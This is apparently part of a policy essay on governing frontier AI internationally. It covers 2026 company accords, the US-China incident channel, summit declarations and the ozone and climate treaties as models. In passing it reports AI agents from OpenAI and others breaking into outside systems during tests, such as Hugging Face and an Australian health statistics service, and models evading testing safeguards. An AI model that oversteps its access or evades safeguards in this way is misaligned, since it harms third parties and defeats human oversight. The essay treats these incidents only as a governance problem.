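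The first lawsuit came within a week, on September 18, when four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would give customers less for their money. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). To win, they will have to show an actual agreement, and similar public statements may not be enough. But even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious about further talks between the companies.

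Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for one to begin safety work. Both can be right, since sharing test methods is legally much easier than agreeing to stop training.

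An American antitrust waiver would not apply abroad. The EU has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, and no treaty on competition policy reconciles it with American law. A law that ordered every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a legislature rather than making a deal with each other. A treaty written into national law would have this one advantage over voluntary restraint.

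### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). When President Xi visited Washington in September, they settled on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

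American officials immediately set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said that a country in the lead should not open its technology to the other side (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

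Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. China's public summary did not mention those subjects.

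A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, a phrase that leaves a lot to judgement. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which an American company's models attacked another American company, might not have qualified. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

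A government can also use a bilateral channel to share only what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had begun attacking Hugging Face on July 10. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would probably have noticed the attack before the US government had anything to report. A working channel would still be valuable, because American officials could use it to answer questions and explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

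Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also vague, since Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major" operations in the same interview, according to AsiaOne. He did not describe any way to verify compliance. The agreement does not restrict what companies build or how they test it.

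### Arguments for leaving it there

One argument for having no global regime is speed. The White House Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the companies had set dates for carrying it out about nine weeks later. A treaty would take years. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts that binding conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so it is fairer to compare having no regime with what governments could actually achieve. Keohane and Victor argue that, on climate, pursuing one comprehensive agreement can divert effort from partial ones that might work.

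Nobody yet knows how best to regulate frontier models, and separate systems let governments experiment. The EU relies on legal duties and a public regulator, while the United States is trying private auditors whom companies choose. If one approach fails, governments using the other can learn from it. But a treaty might make an early mistake hard to correct. For example, a threshold based on the number of operations used to train a model becomes a poor guide to risk if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and changing it could require the consent of every party.

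The last argument is that an understanding between the United States and China alone would address most of the danger and be easier to sustain than one among many states.

That argument works only if the two countries reach an understanding, and so far they have agreed mainly to talk. Each also has reasons to go faster. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and on that view every Chinese advance is a reason for American companies to speed up. The accord does not change this, since a company can follow all of it and still train its next model as quickly as it likes.

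Experiments can also harm people outside the country that conducts them. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, although the company found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia is not part of the US-China dialogue or the accord. Singapore and Brazil had no vote on the American chip rule that now covers them.

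Without a treaty, good rules aren't locked in either, and a company or a new president can abandon a voluntary accord without breaking any law. Keohane and Victor argue that a regime complex needs, among other things, rules clear enough to support long-term investment and some way to penalise those who break them. They rated the climate arrangements of 2010 poorly on both. The AI arrangements do little better. The US-China channel has no public definition of an incident, and of the rules described here, only the EU's carry fines for unsafe general-purpose models.

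Even so, partial and voluntary measures can reduce accidents in testing, though they do much less against misuse.

### The test case without a global regime

Suppose the developer in the test case is American and its rival Chinese. Federal testing is voluntary. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). An executive order in June led to a wider voluntary framework, but the administration had not published it by September 9, when advocates called for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The EU would require an evaluation if the developer sold the model in Europe, but the developer could avoid this by selling only elsewhere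 or by keeping the model for its own use.

If testing revealed the danger, American officials might hear of it and quietly warn hospitals and power companies at home. They would have no duty to tell anyone else. The channel to Beijing is for incidents, and a laboratory discovery may not count as one, since nothing has happened yet. Other countries would find out when the company or the US government chose to tell them.

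The company's board would first decide whether to stop the release, which would risk losing a six-month lead. It is unclear whether the US government could overrule a board that went ahead. Even the Cato Institute, which favours self-regulation, criticises the accord for not explaining when and on what grounds officials may intervene. The European Commission could keep the model out of Europe but could not prevent its use elsewhere. If the company offered to stop only if its competitors did too, it would risk an antitrust suit.

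An auditor might confirm the danger, but the company would have chosen and paid the auditor, and under the accord the findings go to the company's board. Chinese officials could not check them. American officials would know even less about the rival's model, apart from what their intelligence agencies could find out.

Without a global regime, China would have no agreement to refuse. The United States could tighten its chip controls again, which might delay the rival Chinese developer by some months, but the current controls give Beijing no reason to hold that developer back.

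## Declarations: what states sign when nothing binds them

Governments that will not accept a treaty on AI have still signed several declarations about it. A declaration needs no ratification, so a president or prime minister can usually endorse one without a legislative vote, and a successor can ignore it just as easily.

Even a non-binding declaration can usefully show that rival governments recognise the same danger. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where both the United States and China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signers agreed that the most capable models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and loss of control as possible causes, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.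 But a later government may not share the view its predecessor signed. President Trump now calls the technology almost entirely positive.

A declaration can also start work that continues after the summit. The chair's statement *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU, but not China, met leading developers at Bletchley to discuss testing. Six months later the same group agreed to launch a network of public safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The network still exists and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

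A signed text lets critics accuse signers of breaking a promise, not only of being careless. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises made at the Seoul summit, because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Legislators can also borrow from declarations, which is much easier than turning a declaration into a treaty. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish them.

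### Seven texts in three years

| Text | Signers | Notable absences | On dangerous models | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | None |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Companies: 16 at first | China and India (leaders' text) | Companies will set risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | Company frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
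| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom, Russia | No specific promise | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | No major AI power | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission; 32 states by late November | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, India and Japan (at launch) | Asks for testing before deployment and independent evaluation | None |
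| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups; 17 states by late November | United States, China, Google, Meta | Developers will allow outside evaluation and build ways to shut models down | None |
| Bridgetown appeal, 23 November 2026 | None; the hosts issued it | No known commitment from the United States or China | Asks for a shared framework with independent oversight | "Within the next year" |

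The states that signed the Bletchley Declaration promised little, given how alarming they said the risks were. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on those risks, to develop policies that could differ with national circumstances, and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities. A government could honour most of this by funding some research and sending a delegation to the next summit.

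In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), a general text. Ministers from a larger group of countries, again without China, signed a more specific statement, reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It committed them to work out thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

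The strictest promises in Seoul came from companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16 signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed, although its government had not joined the leaders' text. Each company promised to publish a framework that defined the risks it would consider intolerable and explained how it would stay below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This is the only promise in the seven texts to stop building a dangerous model, and each company sets its own limit.

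The February 2025 Paris statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), departs from the earlier summits' focus and is mostly about access to AI, open models, jobs and energy. Its signers "note" the voluntary commitments from those summits and promise further work on transparency and risks to information integrity. The statement omits the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. In *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the agreement did almost nothing for safety and pointed out that the organisers had renamed the "AI Safety Summit" an "AI Action Summit".

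The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) goes further in the same direction. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Its passage on security recognises the importance of technical solutions and suitable policies alongside industry's own measures. Companies made separate promises at the summit, but these concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

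Reported counts of the New Delhi signatories differ, mainly because the list kept growing. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations. The embassy's list has 89: 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture. It includes Bangladesh, which joined after the summit, but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Those two brought the total to 91, the figure in Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

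Between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the number of signatory countries roughly tripled, while the passage on dangerous models shrank to almost nothing. Underdal's law would predict something like this, since a text that every major power will sign has to be acceptable to the least willing of them. But weak wording does not guarantee signatures. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, even though its demands on frontier developers were just as light.

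### The two calls of autumn 2026

The intrusions of summer 2026 led states to address dangerous models in declarations again. On September 21, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Norway and Finland, with 18 other states and the European Commission, published a one-page appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal refers directly to AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real computers.

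It asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" setting up an international body that could write standards, make verification possible and bring governments together once models reach certain levels of ability.

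The last request is the most ambitious idea in the seven texts and their only mention of verification between states. If governments built such an institution, it would come close to the strict treaty used as the standard of comparison. But the signers promised only to call for it. Most of them host no frontier developer, so they were asking for restraint mainly from companies in other countries. By late November the number of states had risen to 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

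The wording on testing also has two weaknesses. A test is mandatory only if somebody can compel it, but under the call, companies would write the requirement into their own protocols. "Pre-deployment" would also usually mean before release to customers, which is too late to prevent accidents like those of 2026.

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of November 9, which sets out what each should do. It came from a meeting that President Macron hosted and is separate from the Paris statement of 2025. The fullest account is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

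Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build mechanisms for interrupting their operation, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and said they planned confidential channels through which employees could report serious risks without reprisal.

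Both groups agreed to work on a common evaluation method, drawing on the network of institutes that began in Seoul. It would cover loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

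These promises are more useful than those made in New Delhi because an outsider could check some of them, such as whether a repository exists. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's summary gave no timetable or penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the companies as permitting "some" independent testing, without specifying how much. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

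Attendance at the meeting does not reliably show who signed. The US Treasury secretary and leaders from the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part. Global News counts Japan among the first endorsers, but the Canadian prime minister's office named only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Two weeks later a UN envoy counted 17 states and 10 developers, while Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. A count of leaders can exceed a count of states because two leaders from one country may sign, as Finland's president and prime minister did in September.

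In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they may enter a market, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. This could make the promises matter, and it would be a considerable threat coming from the EU. But it would need a law, which would be what bound the companies, and the declaration would only supply its wording.

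### Bridgetown and the word "framework"

On November 23 the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" that would include every country and have independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

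A declaration that mentions a "framework" is not necessarily proposing a treaty. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a binding treaty, but the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the American standards agency, is a voluntary guide for organisations, and the "frameworks" that companies promised in Seoul are their own internal policies.

The organisers intended the framework to be voluntary. Head Topics reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems. He told Mark Leon Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the approach was "not uniform global regulation". He suggested common terminology, comparable evaluations, shared lessons from serious incidents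 and near misses, and independently verifiable safeguards.

Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing statement as a political appeal by the two hosts and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The appeal is not an agreement between states, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres also wants a fund to help poorer countries build expertise in AI, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the statement names no donors.

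"Independent oversight" would be the hardest part of the plan to keep voluntary. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, Guterres wants the framework to include independent evaluation of frontier models. Evaluators need access to a model, and a company can refuse unless a law requires it to grant access. Governments could require access without a treaty by each passing a similar law, which would fit Gill's description. This would work only if the countries that host the developers took part.

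The one-year deadline is the only one a government or international body has attached to any of these texts, and it is already uncertain. At the closing press conference, Guterres asked member states "to begin discussions", which they could do within a year without producing a framework. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press for a framework. The UN's next global dialogue on AI is in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland hosts a summit in June. Gill also mentioned the G20 summit in Manchester, but that is in December, after the deadline.

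Barbados had its own reasons for hosting. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model it had bought. A small state could write the right to cut off a model into its purchase contracts without waiting for other states to agree. Making a foreign company pay for damage would be difficult, which is why the Paris Call's promise to clarify liability across borders matters to countries like Barbados.

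### Whether signers keep their promises

The best evidence concerns companies. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 of them made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

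Because the method relies on disclosure, a company with a low score may have kept its promises without publishing the evidence, and companies have some reason to be discreet about their security. But other governments have little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check, so it is still important to measure what companies disclose.

The Seoul commitments produced documents that researchers could examine. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Most of the frameworks did not specify which abilities in a model would lead the company to pause development, although the purpose of the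 Seoul commitments was to hold back a model that had become too dangerous.

These scores depend on how demanding the criteria are, and the Seoul text did not require most of what the researchers looked for, so the scores are better evidence of weak frameworks than of broken promises. It is hard to say how much the commitments changed company behavior. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so this part of the pledge required little that was new from them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which suggests that having a deadline and an audience made a difference.

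OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments two years before their models broke into other organisations' systems. These accidents show that a developer can have a published framework and still fail to contain a test. They do not prove that any of the companies broke its commitments, because each chose its own thresholds.

Governments have kept the easier promises. They continued to meet, and created and maintained the network of institutes. But the Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds, which might eventually have led to real constraints, was missing from the summit text nine months later. The September Call mentions thresholds again but doesn't define any.

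### What a long list of signatures is worth

After the New Delhi summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the long list of signers as evidence that the declaration was empty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more hopeful, arguing that governments can build on any commitment.

Kak is right about that declaration. A text that never mentions risk and that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all sign within days requires nothing difficult of any of them. Her argument is less reliable as a general rule, because the United States and China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe. Wide support can mean that a text is empty or that governments are worried about the same thing, and readers can tell which only from the wording.

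Russell's point depends on somebody building on the declarations. It fits the network of institutes, which began as a promise in Seoul and now has a role in the Paris Call, but it fits the risk thresholds badly because the next summit dropped them. A commitment seems more likely to survive if it creates an office with staff and a budget, because its officials then have a reason to continue the work. The New Delhi text "takes note" of several voluntary platforms, but none has the task of deciding when a model is too dangerous.

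### The test case under a declaration

Suppose the developer in the test case has signed the Paris Call, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but the government of its rival has not. The developer has promised to let independent experts evaluate its model. The signers plan a common evaluation method that would cover cyberattacks and loss of control, but until they finish it, the developer decides what to test and when. It could let its own staff use the model for months before inviting the experts.

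Other states might hear about the danger, but they could not count on being told. The early warnings are for incidents, as is the channel between Washington and Beijing, and may not cover a laboratory discovery. The public repository is for results that are not sensitive, which would exclude a finding that a model can break into power grids. Even if a warning did go out, many countries could do little with it. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six.

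The developer would have a mechanism for shutting the model down, but nobody else could require the developer to use it. If the developer had also signed the Seoul commitments, it would have promised to hold back any model whose risks exceeded thresholds it had set itself. A board that wanted to go ahead could raise the threshold or conclude that the safeguards were good enough.

The promise would still make that decision more awkward. An employee could report the danger through a confidential channel, if the government had set one up. Journalists and legislators could quote the company's own words, and an American regulator might treat a clear breach as deceiving customers. These pressures work best on a company that cares about its reputation and has made a precise promise. They also work slowly, and the rival is only six months behind.

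The outside experts could check the developer's account only as far as the developer let them, and they would have no access to the rival. The rival's government would have broken no promise by staying out, and if it saw the first developer hesitate, it could tell its own company to carry on. Macron's condition for market access might put pressure on the rival if it wanted to sell in Europe, but not if its customers were at home.

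## How framework conventions and protocols work: the ozone and climate treaties

A framework convention binds governments before they have agreed on the details, which they leave to later protocols. Governments have used this method for the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity and tobacco, with very uneven results. They phased out nearly all of the chemicals most harmful to the ozone layer within about two decades under the ozone treaties. Global emissions kept rising under the climate treaties and were still close to their record in 2025.

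### The parts of a framework convention

Framework conventions have no legal definition and follow no fixed model, but they share certain parts: the aims of the whole regime, broad commitments for its parties and a system for running it (Matz-Lück 2009, *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*).

A framework convention's aim can be very general. The aim of the UN climate convention is to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below the level at which human interference with the climate becomes dangerous, but the convention does not specify that level.

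The general duties usually require each party to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies, towards the convention's aim. Villalobos and Maas note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that these duties bind as soon as the convention enters into force, however vague they are. But a breach is hard to prove when a duty requires only "appropriate measures", as in the ozone convention.

Two institutions keep the process going. The conference of the parties (COP), a regular meeting of all member states, reviews progress, takes decisions and negotiates protocols. A secretariat with a permanent staff prepares the meetings and handles the parties' reports. Neither can normally impose new duties on a state that objects.

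Each protocol needs its own ratifications and has its own threshold for entry into force. Most protocols are open only to parties to the convention, but a party to the convention need not join any protocol.

The alternative to a framework convention is a single detailed treaty. Lawyers call this the piecemeal approach because such a treaty regulates one isolated part of a problem as it stands at the time and creates no process for further agreements. A framework convention lets governments settle what they already agree on and leave the rest until the science or politics improves. Villalobos and Maas, citing the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, add that a standing conference assures every party a place in later negotiations, because the other parties can no longer choose whom to negotiate with on each issue.

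Matz-Lück warns that framework conventions with protocols are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties, because they are subject to the same law. A government that would have rejected strict limits in a single treaty can join the convention and reject the protocol.

Some conventions combine the two methods. The Basel Convention of 1989 has detailed rules on shipping hazardous waste between countries, but its negotiators left a later protocol to settle who pays for damage. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to enter into force.

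### Ozone: from no limits to a phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

In the early 1980s, governments could not agree on limits for CFCs. The United States had already banned them in most spray cans and wanted others to follow. The European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity, which would have left its own factories room to increase output. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, therefore provided for research and information exchange but required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring.

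The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Its original terms, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), were modest by later standards. Parties had to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. They only had to stop their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from growing. The protocol counted a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not lower its consumption by closing a factory and importing the same amount. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years.

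Nobody knew whether halving CFCs would be enough, and scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone losses. The negotiators therefore required a review in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels reporting beforehand.

They also made it unusually easy to act on the findings. Under the adjustment procedure, the parties can tighten the limits on any substance already on the protocol's list. They must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Later changes replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The decision takes effect without ratification, normally six months after official notice, and binds every party, including any that voted against it. A government that objects can escape only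 by leaving the protocol.

This removes the unanimity requirement that Underdal's law of the least ambitious program depends on. In practice the parties have reached agreement without outvoting anyone, but a reluctant government negotiates differently when it has no veto. The legal scholar Germelmann sees such powers as the beginnings of secondary legislation, the kind of rules that EU institutions make under the EU's founding treaties.

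The parties soon used the procedure. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The revised limits, reproduced in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), allowed developed countries to use only 25% of their 1986 amount of CFCs in 1994 and none from 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. Developed countries also had to phase out halons by 1994. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out both. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), another set of adjustments, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect on 5 August 1996.

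Bringing a new group of chemicals under control requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) lists among its controlled substances. HFCs, which industry had adopted as a substitute for CFCs, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty now also helps limit climate change. The US Senate approved the Kigali amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, more than the two thirds required.

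### Trade limits and money

The protocol also gave states a reason to join by restricting trade with non-parties. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, a party that exported CFCs to a non-party could no longer subtract those exports when calculating its own consumption. The parties were to extend the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to consider extending it to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-party could avoid these restrictions if it met the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it.

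Poorer states were concerned about the cost. China and India used little CFC per person in the 1980s but planned to equip hundreds of millions of homes with refrigerators. Neither wanted to pay for more expensive chemicals to fix a problem that rich countries had caused. In the original protocol, the parties promised only to "facilitate" aid. In 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

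The combined results are better than those of any other environmental treaty on this scale. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it originally targeted. The ozone hole is recovering slowly because CFCs released decades ago remain in the atmosphere. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

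### Climate: targets that states could refuse

Governments copied this form in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in May 1992 and in force since March 1994. Nearly every state joined, including the United States, whose Senate approved the convention within months of its adoption. The convention encouraged but did not oblige developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels.

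The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, but only for developed countries. The European Community promised to cut its emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, which was easy because its industry had collapsed since then. China and India had no targets, although the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 five months earlier against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits.

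The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 states had ratified it, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%, so after President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining developed countries could reach only 47% without Russia. A rule meant to protect states from acting alone had given Russia a veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, some months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

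Canada had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions rose instead of falling. A country that missed its target was required to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30% as a penalty, but it could avoid this by withdrawing. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, two weeks before the first period ended. Its environment minister said that staying in would have meant spending 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely on emission credits from other countries.

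Morgenstern (2009), in *One, Two or One and a Half Protocols?*, warned that governments urgently needed new rules because Kyoto's targets ran out in 2012. At the last moment, they agreed on a second set for 2013 to 2020, without Japan and Russia. Because this was an amendment, three quarters of the parties had to accept it, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. A comparable change under the ozone protocol's adjustment procedure took effect in less than a year.

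### Paris: binding reports, voluntary numbers

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is also a treaty under the climate convention, although its negotiators did not call it a protocol. Its goal is to limit warming to well below 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and preferably to 1.5°C. Each state is legally required to submit a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, renew it every five years, and report on its emissions and progress. The state chooses the size of its pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it, but must take domestic measures towards it.

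On the last day of the Paris climate talks, American lawyers found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies, where they had expected "should". "Shall" would have made the targets legally binding, and the agreement might then have needed Senate approval. The organisers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction, and President Obama joined the agreement without a Senate vote.

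The Paris Agreement entered into force within 11 months of its adoption, although it had to be ratified by at least 55 states producing at least 55% of global emissions, a threshold much like Kyoto's. States ratified quickly because they had chosen most of their commitments themselves.

The agreement relies on each round of pledges being stronger than the last, and so far this has not worked well. The latest figures come from the UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about as much as in 2024. To limit peak warming to 1.7 to 1.8°C, the lowest still possible, emissions would have to fall by 45% from their 2025 level by 2035. If states fully carried out their pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15%.

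The UN Environment Programme projects warming by 2100 of up to 2.8°C with current policies, 2.6°C if states meet their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their separate net-zero targets (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). A year earlier, it projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if states met their pledges (PBL, *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, 2025). The outlook has worsened because the United States has withdrawn and scientists have revised their estimates of past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

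A separate UN count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), puts the cut by 2035 at only 6% from 2019 levels, which were lower than those in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* compares the new pledges with those for 2030 and also finds no acceleration in annual cuts.

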